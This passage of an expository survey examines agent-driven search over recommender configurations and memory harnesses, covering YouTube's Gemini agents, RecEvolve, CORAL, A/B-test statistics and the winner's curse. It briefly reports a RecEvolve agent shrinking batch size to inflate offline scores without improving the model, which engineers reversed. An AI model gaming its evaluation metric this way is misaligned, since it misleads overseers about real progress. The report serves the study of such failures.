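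The loop later selected the patch with the trained search model, using 744 validation questions from other personas. It also checked that the patch did no harm on two further benchmarks, but used only 50 and 36 questions from them. The team then scored the patch once on the official test set of 5,000 questions from 200 personas that the loop had never seen. Accuracy was 67.7%, up from 63.4% for the starting harness.

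The table compares Reglos with three other memory systems and with a model that simply receives the chat history. Every row uses the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, to generate answers.

| System | PersonaMem-v2 | LongMemEval-S | BEAM (500,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reglos | 67.7% | 84.0% | 65.6 |
| EverOS | 53.6% | 80.4% | 58.3 |
| MemOS | 53.8% | 73.0% | 62.9 |
| Mem0 | 45.0% | 65.6% | 66.8 |
| Chat history | 49.3% | 68.0% | 40.8 |

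With GPT-5.6 Luna answering instead, Reglos scored 62.1% on PersonaMem-v2 and 87.2% on LongMemEval-S, again the highest of these systems. Some of the lead comes from a page of instructions on how to use memory. When the team gave EverOS the same instructions, its score on PersonaMem-v2 rose to 58.9%, which cut the lead from 14.1 points to 8.8.

The last patch mainly improved accuracy on questions about forgotten information (from 64.4% to 78.1%) and another person's details (from 21.3% to 35.4%). Accuracy barely changed on the user's own preferences (from 65.6% to 66.1%) and fell on private data (from 91.8% to 88.1%). Each answer also took 4.5 more model calls.

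Much of this gain may not carry over to ordinary conversation, where people do not usually give an assistant four candidate replies. One part of the patch checks each candidate and marks any that draws on something the user wanted forgotten or on facts about somebody else. The patch raised accuracy on the 744 validation questions from 64.5% to 69.6% with this check, but lowered it to 63.4% without it.

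In an analysis of 159 wrong answers, 48% depended on a fact the user had never stated, so no memory system could have supplied it. In 16%, the user had stated the fact but the system failed to save it, and in 4% the system had saved it but failed to find it. In 31%, the fact was in the prompt and the model still chose the wrong answer. More conversation with the same user could help with the unstated facts, but the other failures need a better harness or model.

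Reglos thus combines personalisation and an automated search over configurations in one product, but so far the search has relied on benchmark questions. The app already records when users correct or delete a memory, and the team plans to feed those events to the outer loop next.

### Limits on learning through a harness

Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, analyse how well an agent can adapt to one person when the underlying model stays fixed. Their harness belongs to a single user, whereas the harness in Reglos serves everyone, so in this notation it is part of u. They split the distance between the agent's behaviour and the user's ideal into three errors:

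total gap = approximation error + generalisation error + optimisation error

Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best possible harness of a given type. Generalisation error arises because the agent has seen only limited feedback and may have learned the wrong lessons from it. Optimisation error arises when the updating procedure fails to find the harness that best fits that feedback.

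Their approximation theorem compares adding text to the prompt with intervening in what the agent does. It assumes that the model learned a set of behaviours in training, and that prompt text changes how likely each behaviour is but not the behaviours themselves. Text can then produce only mixtures of behaviours the model already has. If the user's ideal lies measurably outside what text can reach, rewriting the prompt cannot close the gap, but a harness that computes values or rewrites actions may close it completely. This limit applies directly to strict request-time personalisation, which changes only the model's input.

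Experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated set of phone apps fit this account. Adding an instruction to the prompt to end text messages with the user's first name cut violations from 100% to zero. But the agent still got 44% wrong when instructed to keep a running total of payments to each recipient, and 78% wrong when instructed to use the user's habitual payment card. Both figures fell to zero when code in the harness kept the total and worked out the card. How much an agent can do from instructions alone depends on the model, and a stronger one might manage more.

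The result on generalisation concerns the length of the memory. Suppose that a user has d independent yes-or-no preferences, the memory holds L statements, and the agent has n pieces of feedback to divide among them. Each piece is correct with probability ½ + γ. The expected gap is then at most

(d − L)₊/d + L · exp(−2γ²⌊n/L⌋)

The first term is the share of preferences that the memory leaves out, and it is zero once L reaches d. The second term is an upper limit on the damage from wrong statements, and it grows with L because there is less feedback for each statement. With 10 preferences, 200 pieces of feedback and 80% reliability (γ = 0.3), the bound is 0.50 for 5 statements, 0.27 for 10 and 0.67 for 12.

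This is an upper bound, so its rise does not prove that performance gets worse. In the experiments, violations of eight preferences fell from about 77% with no memory to 20% with ten statements, then rose slightly to between 25% and 27% with 20 to 150 statements. But the longer memories reused statements from a fixed pool, so the rise may have come from the model handling long, repetitive instructions badly rather than from thinner evidence.

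The theorem on optimisation explains how an agent can stop improving while feedback keeps coming in. Imagine giving the updating procedure the best harness that the evidence supports. If the procedure would still change it, for instance by turning a complaint about a missing signature into a rule about politeness, then it cannot settle there. Under the paper's assumptions, the harness does settle into a stable pattern, but the optimisation error stays above

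μβ₀² / (2(1 + ρ)²)

Here β₀ measures how far the procedure keeps moving away from the best harness, μ measures how quickly errors grow with that distance, and ρ, which is below 1, measures how much of the difference between two harnesses remains after an update. A less biased procedure, with a smaller β₀, lowers this floor, but more feedback does not.

Gan and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by adapting four published updating methods and running each for 24 interactions with a user who had five preferences. The agent violated 88% of the applicable preferences without memory and 7% when the prompt listed them all. Two methods ended with violation rates near 48% and one near 57%, with most of the improvement in the first six interactions. The fourth did barely better than no memory. A bias in updating could cause this plateau, but so could missing information, because the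 feedback for two of the five preferences showed which field was wrong but not what it should contain. If all five applied equally often, an agent that learned the other three perfectly and never guessed these two correctly would still violate 40% of the applicable preferences.

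## Search over candidate changes

*Search* here means generating alternatives to the configuration Φ, comparing them, and keeping one because of its score. The nightly run produces one new model for Ines's video service, and her viewing history provides new input to that model, but neither creates an alternative version of the service to compare with the current one.

In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, whose loop has one function each for generating (P), assessing (F) and retaining (R) a change, one round of search over Φ is

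Φₜ₊₁ = R(Φₜ, F(P(Φₜ)))

Suppose the agent at the video service is adjusting how heavily the ranker weighs last evening's viewing. The current weight is 1, and P proposes 1.5, 2 and 3. F is a week-long A/B test, in which viewers watch an average of 420 minutes with the current weight and 423, 427 and 418 with the alternatives. If the differences are too large to be chance, R keeps the version with the highest average, and the next round starts from a weight of 2. A single candidate would also be enough for a search, because R could still choose between it and the current version.

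A process that lacks one of the three functions is not a search. Some of the methods that Zhou and colleagues classify, such as agents that write notes into their own memory, keep every change without a separate test. Others check only that new code compiles or fits its interface. Neither kind uses a score to choose between versions.

Selecting changes by score can also discard useful ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent whose web searches keep failing because it sends dates in the wrong format. If the agent edits its logging code, it will see the cause the next time a search fails. But the logging edit does not raise the agent's score, so a rule that requires a higher score would reject it, and the agent might never find the fault.

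### Gradient descent and validation gates

One objection to this definition is that scheduled retraining already involves search. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is a search over weights, and a validation gate is used to select between two models. Both look like generating, assessing and retaining candidates.

Scheduled retraining and per-user personalisation differ from a search over Φ in what they vary, how many alternatives they generate, and whether the results guide the next proposals.

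| Process | What varies | Alternatives | Do results steer the next proposals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | θ | One per step | Yes, through the gradient |
| Nightly run with a gate | θ | One per night | No, unless training continues from the winner |
| Grid search over settings | Φ | A list fixed in advance | No |
| The agent's loop | Φ | Several per round | Yes |

Gradient descent is excluded because it varies only θ. The third question alone would not exclude it, since gradient descent steers very effectively. It also cannot choose between training objectives, because it uses the objective to measure error. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict clicks will have a lower error than one trained to predict clicks and satisfaction, because the first task is easier. Picking the lower error would favour the easier objective even if viewers were worse off. Comparing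 the two objectives requires a score from outside the training run.

The gate also varies only θ. If the operator continues training from the previous weights, the gate's decision affects where the next run starts, so the loop resembles a slow search over θ, but it never generates a second Φ.

A grid search meets the definition of search because it tries every combination on a prepared list and compares their scores to choose one. It is not closed-loop search, because the results do not affect what it tries next.

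### Agents that never stop adapting

A more general objection comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) treats learning as an implicit search and defines a continual learner as an agent whose search never ends. On that account, a recommender that retrains every night indefinitely is also carrying out an endless search.

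Their argument starts with an agent λ, which is any rule that turns a history h of actions and observations into a choice of action. A *basis* is a set of simpler agents, and a *learning rule* σ picks one member of the basis for each history. The basis generates λ if, for every history that can occur,

λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

The agent λ always acts as the member of the base that σ has picked would act. The theorem is that, for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate that agent without containing it. One can therefore describe any agent as if it were searching, even one that never changes its weights.

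Whether the video service's ranker counts as a continual learner when its weights are frozen depends on the choice of basis. Suppose the basis is all agents that each show one fixed homepage whatever happens. The frozen ranker then counts as a continual learner as long as Ines's viewing keeps changing her page, because it keeps switching between members of the basis. If the basis is instead all rankers with fixed weights, the frozen ranker is not a continual learner, because it is already a member and its search is over.

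Abel and colleagues accept that their definition depends on the basis, but reply that the choice of basis is not arbitrary, because designers can build only certain networks and run only certain learning rules. A network's architecture supplies a natural basis whose members are settings of the weights, and gradient descent is a learning rule that moves between them. With this basis, nightly retraining is an endless search over the weights θ, but not over Φ, because the architecture and learning rule stay the same.

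Their experiment includes both levels of search. An agent had to earn rewards in a grid world that switched at random between ten sets of rules, with a 0.1% chance of switching at each step. One version of the agent kept a constant learning rate of 0.1, while the other reduced its rate to zero over time and so stopped learning. Across 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more. Each agent searched over its own estimates of which actions were valuable, while the researchers compared the two learning-rate configurations from outside.

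Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply this theory to deployed systems. They accept periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule, but distinguish retraining that people or an external pipeline trigger from updates that the agent itself decides to make. This distinction is useful, but an agent that chooses when to retrain may still use the same Φ every time.

### Outcomes as training data and as scores

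Defining outcome-driven search as any process in which live results influence the next version would be too broad, because it would include almost every recommender that retrains on clicks. If viewers click on sailing documentaries on Monday, those clicks enter D, and Tuesday's model ranks such documentaries higher.

Behdin and colleagues describe a much faster case. Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day. It learns by reinforcement from how programmers respond to its suggestions. Each cycle of deployment and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers' responses influence every update, but the updates change θ to increase a fixed reward. The described loop has no step that proposes a different reward or architecture.

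Search differs from retraining mainly in how it uses outcomes. In retraining, a click is a training example, evidence that a video suited a particular viewer in a particular situation. It does not show whether another version of the ranker would have done better, because only one version produced the page. In a search, the service totals the outcomes under each version and uses those totals to choose between versions.

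In the example at the start, a weight of 2 produced 427 minutes and a weight of 3 produced 418. The service would have adopted 3 if those results had been reversed. Different clicks in Monday's logs would have led the nightly run to produce different weights, but Φ would have stayed the same.

### Earlier black-box tuning

Automated search over configurations is older than language-model agents. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes a Google service for black-box optimisation, which means finding a good input to a function when the only way to learn about the function is to try inputs and observe the results. The input might be a model's learning rate and number of layers, and the output might be the model's accuracy after training.

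A user of Vizier first lists the parameters and the values each may take, which can be a range of numbers, a set of whole numbers, or a list of named options. The user's program then repeatedly requests suggested settings, runs a trial with them and reports the score. For studies with fewer than a thousand trials, Vizier by default fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of untried settings and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then suggests settings with a high expected improvement over the best result so far.

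The score for a candidate change can come from live users. The Morning Paper's *Google Vizier* (2017) lists automated A/B testing of Google's web properties among the service's uses, including tuning user interface parameters. Google was therefore already using production outcomes to score automated proposals in 2017. Vizier assumes that the relationship between parameters and score stays the same during a study, which is a strong assumption when the score depends on users' behaviour.

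Language models add a way to generate candidates that nobody has listed in advance. Vizier can choose only among listed options. It could choose between two optimisers and tune their learning rates, but it could try a new kind of network layer only if an engineer had already written that layer and added it to the list. An agent that writes code can propose the layer itself. Its search is still limited by the files it may edit, its instructions and the model's knowledge.

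### YouTube's two levels

The YouTube system that Wang and colleagues describe combines a search of this kind with ordinary model training. The lower level is training:

θ*(Φ) = argmin over θ of L_proxy(D; θ, Φ)

For a given configuration, training finds weights that minimise the proxy loss L_proxy, the error in predicting an engineered reward built from viewers' behaviour. The reward stands in for long-term satisfaction, which YouTube cannot observe directly. The upper level is the search:

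Φ* = argmax over Φ of M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

The search looks for the configuration Φ whose trained model does best on the live metrics M while resource use G, such as training computation, stays within a limit C. Φ includes the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights during training), the network architecture, and the reward definition. In practice, the system looks for better configurations but cannot establish that any one is the best possible.

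Evaluating the upper level takes days or weeks of noisy live data, so the system divides the work between two agents based on Google's Gemini models. The *offline agent* starts afresh each day and wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the finished ones. It takes one of three roles. In the optimiser and architecture roles, it scores its proposals by L_proxy. In the reward role it cannot, for the reason given earlier, so it uses measures such as the correlation between the model's predictions and whether people watched a video for a long time. It can also query viewing logs for ideas, for example by checking whether shared videos have longer watch times.

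The team divided the work into roles because a single agent given the whole codebase began producing fabricated details once the prompt reached about 400,000 tokens. Each role instead changes about ten lines of a roughly 1,000-line model definition.

The *online agent* runs once a day and ranks the candidates. Those that newly enter the top K get a full training run and a share of live traffic. The agent shuts down any running experiment whose candidate has dropped out of the top K. Its prompt contains guardrails, such as a limit on how far a particular metric may rise.

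Both agents read the *experiment journal*, a record of every configuration tried, its offline score and any live results. The offline agent uses it to avoid kinds of changes that lowered the loss but failed with viewers. The journal stores each candidate as a short list of differences from the production configuration, so about a hundred past attempts fit into one prompt. The team also found that the model made fewer errors when asked for differences than when asked for a complete configuration, where it tended to leave out settings that should have stayed the same.

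### One candidate from proposal to live test

The production network passed its inputs through two successive layers of 128 units and then normalised the result. After hundreds of other ideas, the agent in the architecture role proposed a *gated path*, which keeps one layer of 128 units and splits its output into two branches of 32 units each. The value branch produces ordinary numbers, and the gate branch produces numbers between 0 and 1. The network multiplies them pairwise, so a value of 2.0 becomes 1.8 if its gate is 0.9 and 0.2 if its gate is 0.1. Because the gate depends on the input, the network can keep a signal strong for one viewer and suppress it for another.

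A candidate like this goes through the following steps:

1. The offline agent writes the change in code, with a brief explanation of why it might help.
2. The system trains a model with the change on recent logs, which typically takes hours, and computes its loss.
3. The result goes into the journal, where the online agent compares it with the other candidates.
4. If the candidate reaches the top K, the online agent trains it for production and assigns it live traffic.
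5. The agent collects the live metrics and adds them to the journal, and engineers review them.

In its live test, the gated path raised the YouTube-level metric by 0.06% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.11%) and the metric for the surface where the model runs by 0.14% (0.08% to 0.21%). The agent later refined the winning design by replacing the function that computes the gate and adding normalisation. This sequence is the step from Φₜ to Φₜ₊₁ and then to the next proposal.

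### Live results

Wang and colleagues report seven changes to the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page and two on another surface. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser (RMSprop) | +0.06% [+0.03, +0.09] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| Training four times faster | −0.01% [−0.05, +0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, +0.13] |
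| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% [−0.03, +0.05] | +0.09% [+0.04, +0.15] |
| Gated path | +0.06% [+0.02, +0.11] | +0.14% [+0.08, +0.21] |
| Refined gate | −0.02% [−0.05, +0.01] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| New reward signal | +0.05% [+0.02, +0.08] | +0.17% [+0.13, +0.22] |
| Tuned reward settings | +0.05% [+0.01, +0.08] | +0.21% [+0.13, +0.29] |
| Other surface: new optimiser (FTRL) | +0.03% [+0.01, +0.05] | +0.16% [+0.06, +0.26] |
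| Other surface: Wide & Deep architecture | +0.08% [+0.04, +0.13] | +1.10% [+0.98, +1.22] |

On the watch page, six of the seven changes clearly improved the surface metric, but only four clearly improved the YouTube-level one. The two speed changes were meant to cut training time without harming the product, so the team wanted results near zero. The refined gate's result is harder to interpret because it improved the surface metric but may have done nothing for YouTube as a whole, perhaps because viewing moved from one part of the site to another.

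Tuning the reward settings is the purest example of search by production outcome, because the online agent adjusted four settings using only live tests. In two weeks it found a combination that improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months of trying.

The team compared the agents' improvements with all manually developed launches on the surface over the previous six months. On average, the improvements outperformed 64% of those launches on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the surface-level metric. A typical manual launch would outperform about 50%, so the agents' advantage is moderate. The comparison covers only changes that were good enough to launch, so it doesn't show how many proposals failed for each success. The agents ran about 100 experiments a week, while the manual process ran between 1 and 10, so some of the advantage could come from making more attempts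 rather than from having better ideas on average.

The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, excluding the cost of training and testing the candidates. That cost is the same per candidate whether a person or an agent proposes it, so the total grows with the number of experiments.

These results come from Google employees describing their own system, and they name the metrics only as "YouTube-level" and "surface-level", so it is unclear whether the +0.06% is a change in viewing time, survey answers or something else. The published code for the new reward also omits its key terms. The second surface had different data and features, so its result is some evidence that the method works beyond one model. Its large gain of 1.10% may partly reflect an older or weaker starting architecture.

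### How much the journal helps

Wang and colleagues also tested the agent with less information about past results. The task was to improve the optimiser, and each version of the agent had six runs of 70 ideas. The scores are normalised losses, so lower is better.

| Version of the agent | Normalised loss |
|---|---|
| Full history, sorted by score | −0.84 [−1.70, −0.01] |
| Five best past results only | −0.72 [−1.49, +0.05] |
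| Full history, no "expert engineer" role in the prompt | −0.52 [−1.43, +0.38] |
| Full history, sorted by date | +0.06 [−0.93, +1.05] |
| Best past result only | +0.11 [−0.76, +0.98] |
| Full history, smaller language model | +0.85 [+0.66, +1.05] |
| No history | +1.05 [+0.94, +1.16] |

The version with no history is still a search, because it generates candidates and scores them. But it cannot use past results to propose new candidates, which makes it comparable to random search guided by the model's general knowledge. It did much worse than the version with full history, which is good evidence that using past results matters. The smaller model did almost as badly with the full history as the larger one did with none, so access to past results is not enough if the model uses them poorly.

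The differences among the better versions are much less certain. Wang and colleagues call the expert role critical, but the intervals with and without it overlap almost entirely. The test also measured only offline loss on one component, not how much a record of live results improves later live results.

### Other systems and what they vary

*RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google system, which searches over the architecture, loss function and learning-rate schedule of a retrieval model. This model picks promising items for a recommender by representing users and items as lists of numbers and finding close matches. The system keeps a change if it raises NDCG by more than a set margin without harming other measures. Otherwise it restores the previous code. NDCG is an offline measure of how near the top the model places the right items.

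In about two days, RecEvolve's agent completed 41 experiments and raised NDCG from 0.4796 to 0.5751, a gain of 19.9%. The largest improvement came from giving more weight in training to videos that people watched for longer. RecEvolve chose the winning candidate offline and then ran only that one in a live A/B test, where it increased user satisfaction by 3.77%. YouTube's system, by contrast, feeds live results back into its proposals.

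In a separate session, the agent raised the offline scores without improving the model. It cut the batch size, the number of examples the model processes together, from about 8,000 to 1,000. In this kind of training, the other items in the batch serve as the wrong answers, so a smaller batch makes the task easier. A random guess would put the right item in the top 50 about 0.6% of the time with a batch of 8,000 and 5% of the time with a batch of 1,000. People noticed the problem and reversed the change.

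Pan and colleagues also report that the agent sometimes retested ideas that had already failed, even though the system kept a record of them. After its best result, it made a series of small adjustments and had to reverse them all.

*AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches over the settings that combine models' outputs in Google Discover, a personalised content feed. Changing these settings can change the order of articles while the model parameters θ stay the same. Suppose a ranking model predicts a 30% chance that a reader will click on article A and a 10% chance that they will finish it, and 20% and 25% for article B. If the final score is 0.7 × click + 0.3 × finish, A ranks first, with 0.240 to B's 0.215. With equal weights, B ranks first, with 0.225 to A's 0.200.

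AgenticRecTune skips offline scoring. One agent proposes settings, a second filters them, and the remaining settings go into live A/B tests, subject to a user's review. A shared memory stores the results, which inform the next proposals and can narrow the range of values the agents explore. In the last stage of ranking, new settings raised a diversity metric by 3.43% and two engagement metrics by 0.21% and 0.29%. Wu and colleagues describe the improvements as statistically significant but give no confidence intervals. Like the YouTube team, they do not name the engagement metrics.

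Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent searches over configurations of the models that rank advertisements. It tests ideas separately, combines the promising ones, and then spends most of its effort on the best combinations, within a computing budget that engineers approve. Because training can take days, the agent shuts down after starting a job and resumes when the job finishes. It uses a database of past experiments to generate new ideas. The agent scores configurations through training experiments and outputs a proposal to launch, so the loop, as Meta describes it, does not depend on live outcomes.

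According to Meta, the agent doubled average accuracy over a baseline across six models. The company does not define accuracy or the baseline, so the figure is hard to assess. Meta also reports that three engineers produced launch proposals for eight models, work that would previously have needed sixteen engineers.

*AgentX* (2026) describes a production recommender in which agents propose changes, write the code and run A/B tests. Another process revises the agents using records of their earlier work. In the notation above, this changes P as well as Φ, so a successful round can alter how the system generates its next candidates.

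## Scoring changes by production outcomes

YouTube's search relies partly on production outcomes, which are results from real use after a change goes live. They can be used to score a change only if a comparison shows that the change caused them. Suppose Ines's video service installs a new ranker on a Friday and viewing rises by 8% over the weekend. That rise is a production outcome, but it can't be used to score the ranker without a comparison, because viewing may rise by 8% every weekend.

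| Score | Do real users receive the new version? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | No | The logs show responses only to what the old version displayed |
| Simulator | No | Simulated users reproduce the errors of the model behind them |
| Model judge | No | The judge has to predict the effect from a description or a piece of code |
| Viewing before and after launch | Yes | Anything else that changed at the same time affects the result |
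| A/B test | Yes | Small effects take many users and often weeks to detect |

A production outcome can be a poor measure of what the operator wants. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), models trained only on signals such as watch time tend to favour short-term value and miss the interests that matter for long-term use. Meta therefore added feedback from users on how well videos match their interests.

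### Errors in cheap scores

A score that takes little compute can put candidates in the wrong order. In one round of *Try Before You Evolve*, an agent proposed three edits to a recommender's training code. After a short training run, the first edit, which replaced the loss function, had a loss of 6.2, while the other two had losses of about 1.05. Only the first edit ranked items better than the current model. The losses were on different scales, so comparing them would have led the agent to discard the best edit.

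The original loss function was also misleading by itself. It measured whether the model scored the right item above one random item, and the model failed at this only 6.4% of the time. But in 55% of cases, at least one of 32 random items scored higher than the right one, and a real recommender has to pick from tens of thousands.

Scores from a fitted model of users can be wrong by much more. The analyst fits the model to past data on how people respond, then uses it to predict what a new policy would have achieved. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that this method can show stable gains of around 60% when the true effect is zero. The policy that looks best is often one whose effect the model happens to overestimate, and evaluating it with the same model repeats the error. Of 55 papers they identified in the journal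 *Management Science*, 53 relied on such evaluations.

The evidence on model judges is mixed. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of recommendation strategies with the results of live tests at the short-video company Kuaishou. The overall rating correlated with the live result at 0.67 and had an AUC of 0.87, so a strategy that worked usually got a higher rating than one that failed. In *Try Before You Evolve*, a judge that read code edits did slightly worse than chance at predicting which would improve offline ranking, with an AUC of 0.36, but with only 27 edits, this result is compatible with no relation at all. The paper attributes the result to the fact that an edit's effect depends on how training responds to the data, which a judge cannot tell from the code.

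### The price of a live result

Live tests avoid these errors, but they are slow and noisy. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group of an A/B test is

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across users and δ is the difference to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If σ is as large as the average outcome, detecting a 1% change takes 160,000 users in each group, and detecting a 0.16% change takes about 6.25 million.

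Many teams use offline scores for most attempts and live tests for a few. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes an agent that works on a search-ranking model whose training jobs take hours. The team valued offline gains mainly as a fast signal between attempts, and a live test of the agent's work showed a 0.23% rise in search volume. Sortify, the ranking system in *Let the Agent Steer* (2026), ran 30 rounds of optimisation across two markets. Its main offline target is how much expected sales value influences the order of items, and the team also evaluated how well offline results carried over to live ones.

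### CORAL's loop

Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe a system at Meta in which a language model adjusts a live recommender every three days and learns from the measured results. In the notation used for YouTube, it looks for

Φ*ₜ = argmax over Φ of Mₜ(Φ), subject to Gₜ(Φ) ≤ C

where M is engagement, G is the running cost and C is the budget. The weights θ do not appear because the loop trains nothing. The subscript t appears because the best configuration changes as users, content and the surrounding models change. The aim is to keep the total shortfall small over many cycles:

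Σₜ [Mₜ(Φ*ₜ) − Mₜ(Φₜ)]

Suppose the best configuration would bring 100, 100 and 103 sessions in three cycles, and the deployed one brings 99, 100 and 100. The shortfall is four sessions, three of them from the last cycle, when the best configuration changed and the deployed one was not updated to match. An operator cannot calculate this shortfall in practice because nobody knows the best configuration, so it defines the goal but cannot be used as a score.

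The first deployment was on a video service that gathers its candidate videos from several sources. Each source may supply a certain share of a fixed total, and engineers typically set these shares by hand and seldom revise them. CORAL goes through the same steps in every cycle:

1. An analysis tool summarises how many videos each source supplied, how many led to engaged views, and how these figures have changed.
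2. A retrieval tool fetches the last three cycles from memory, including past configurations, their outcomes and the model's own written assessments.
3. An attribution tool estimates the effect of the last configuration.
4. The language model proposes an adjustment for each source within fixed limits, with a reason and a level of confidence.
5. An optimiser brings the proposal within the budget.
6. The system applies the result to the live service, where it stays until the next cycle.

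The fifth step is a *projection*, which replaces any proposal that exceeds the budget with the closest one that fits. This keeps the deployed allocation within the budget even if the language model gets its arithmetic wrong. Proposals already within the budget go through unchanged. Suppose three sources may supply 1,000 videos in total and the model proposes 500, 330 and 230, which is 60 too many. If closeness means straight-line distance, the optimiser subtracts 20 from each and deploys 480, 310 and 210.

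The agent's memory covers three cycles of three days each, or nine days. Azhar and colleagues kept it short because older results may no longer hold, and they describe the number and length of cycles as sensible defaults that they did not tune. With a memory this short, the agent could repeat a failed change two weeks later.

The loop does not change the weights of the language model or the recommender, but the configuration persists, so the last allocation would stay in place if Meta switched the agent off.

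The agent makes about ten calls to the language model per cycle, regardless of the number of users. Azhar and colleagues estimate the total cost at tens of dollars per deployment.

### Attributing an effect to a change

Each configuration stays in place for a full cycle, so the attribution tool can compare the days before a change with the days after it. If there is an A/B test, the tool can also use the measured difference between users with and without the new configuration.

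The before-and-after comparison is much weaker evidence because it mixes the effect of the change with the effects of everything else that happened. Three-day windows make this worse, since a cycle from Friday to Sunday may follow one from Tuesday to Thursday, and an 8% weekend rise would hide a real gain of 0.16%. In an A/B test, both groups go through the same weekend. Azhar and colleagues acknowledge that the best cycle length may depend on seasonality, but they do not say how often the agent had to rely on the weaker comparison.

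Even a well-controlled test only covers the period in which it runs. A three-day test can show whether people open an app more often during those days, but not whether they will still use it in six months.

### CORAL's results

On the video service, the agent based its first proposal on a single window of statistics and had no past outcomes to draw on. Watch time rose slightly, and sessions did not change significantly. In the second round, the agent moved the budget between sources more aggressively but overcorrected, and the result was neutral. The third reported round combines several further cycles. In a test on millions of users, the final allocation raised video-viewing sessions by 0.16% and total watch time by 0.15%, at no additional serving cost.

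The team then let the agent set separate allocations for different groups of users. For new users, it shifted budget from sources that rely on long user histories to sources that use video content and the current context. Sessions in this group rose by 0.23%.

On another service, the agent decided how much computing power to use for each segment of users. In the first round, it changed the allocation for some segments and cut costs by millions of dollars a year. In the second, it extended the change to more segments and raised savings by 44%, with no statistically significant change in engagement. Azhar and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so it is unclear how large a loss of engagement the test could have missed.

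### Feedback or a schedule

Azhar and colleagues argue that measured feedback is what separates their loop from one "merely re-run on a schedule". CORAL also runs on a schedule, so the difference has to lie in what each run uses. A system that reruns the same optimiser on new statistics oₜ computes

Φₜ = Optimise(oₜ)

while CORAL computes

Φₜ = Optimise(oₜ, past configurations and their measured effects)

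After the neutral second round, the first system could propose the same aggressive shift again if the statistics still looked the same, whereas CORAL had evidence against repeating it.

This is a sound way to define the difference, but the experiments do not establish that feedback caused the gains. The team did not run the agent on the same schedule with the outcomes removed from its memory. The final allocation may have done better because its statistics were newer, because the agent had made more attempts, or partly by chance. The YouTube team's offline comparison of agents with and without a journal suggests that past results can help a great deal, but the task was different. On the second service, the agent extended a successful change to more segments, which an engineer following a gradual rollout plan would also have done.

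The paper also omits the length of the tests and the name of the language model. The third round pools several cycles, so readers cannot tell how many attempts the improvement took. The language model uses the measured effects to choose whether to continue in the same direction or turn back. There is no fixed score above which a change is kept.

### False winners

A loop that runs many live tests will sometimes promote a change that does nothing. If a service tests 20 worthless candidates independently, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false winner is

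1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 100 candidates it is over 99%.

The share of winners that are false depends on how good the proposals are. If 10 of 100 candidates help and the tests detect half of those, the service adopts five real winners. At a 5% false positive rate, it also adopts an average of 4.5 of the 90 worthless candidates. Nearly half of the changes it adopts do nothing, even though every test was sound.

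Selection also exaggerates the measured gains, an effect called the *winner's curse*. The YouTube-level results in the previous section had a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points. If 20 candidates with no real effect went through tests that precise, the best would show a gain of about 0.04% on average. The reported gains of 0.05% to 0.08% are larger, but judging them properly requires knowing how many candidates reached a live test.

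*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several ways to measure the exaggeration. Suppose version A's true gain is 0.10% and its measured gain is 0.08%, while version B's true gain is 0.04% and its measured gain is 0.12%. The service picks B, whose measured gain is 0.02 percentage points above A's true gain and 0.08 points above its own. Someone forecasting next year's viewing needs the second figure.

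The errors add up when a company credits a team with the sum of its successful tests. *MUSE* (2025) cites work by Lee and Shen from 2018 showing that adding up only the significant results can overstate the total. Testing every winner again on new users would correct this, but *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls replication on a large scale prohibitively expensive and proposes to shrink the estimates instead. In the simplest form of shrinkage, the corrected gain is

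measured gain × τ²/(τ² + s²)

where τ is the typical size of true effects in past experiments and s is the standard error of the test. If both are 0.02 points, a measured gain of 0.06% becomes 0.03%.

### Reused benchmarks

Reusing the same test data creates a further problem, because later candidates adapt to its quirks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads a loop to accept changes that aren't real improvements. The team's agent improved a program that predicts forest cover types. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes, and a promotion rule compared them with the current version on a fixed evaluation set. The team ran each promotion rule with 30 random seeds. It then checked every promotion on 50,000 examples that the loop never used, and counted a promotion as false if it did not improve the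 program's performance on those examples.

The table below shows some of the results for an evaluation set of 2,000 examples. The last column is the *optimism gap*, the amount by which the reused set overstated the final improvement.

| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True improvement (points) | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score among the candidates | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
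| Population search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Same test, corrected for 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

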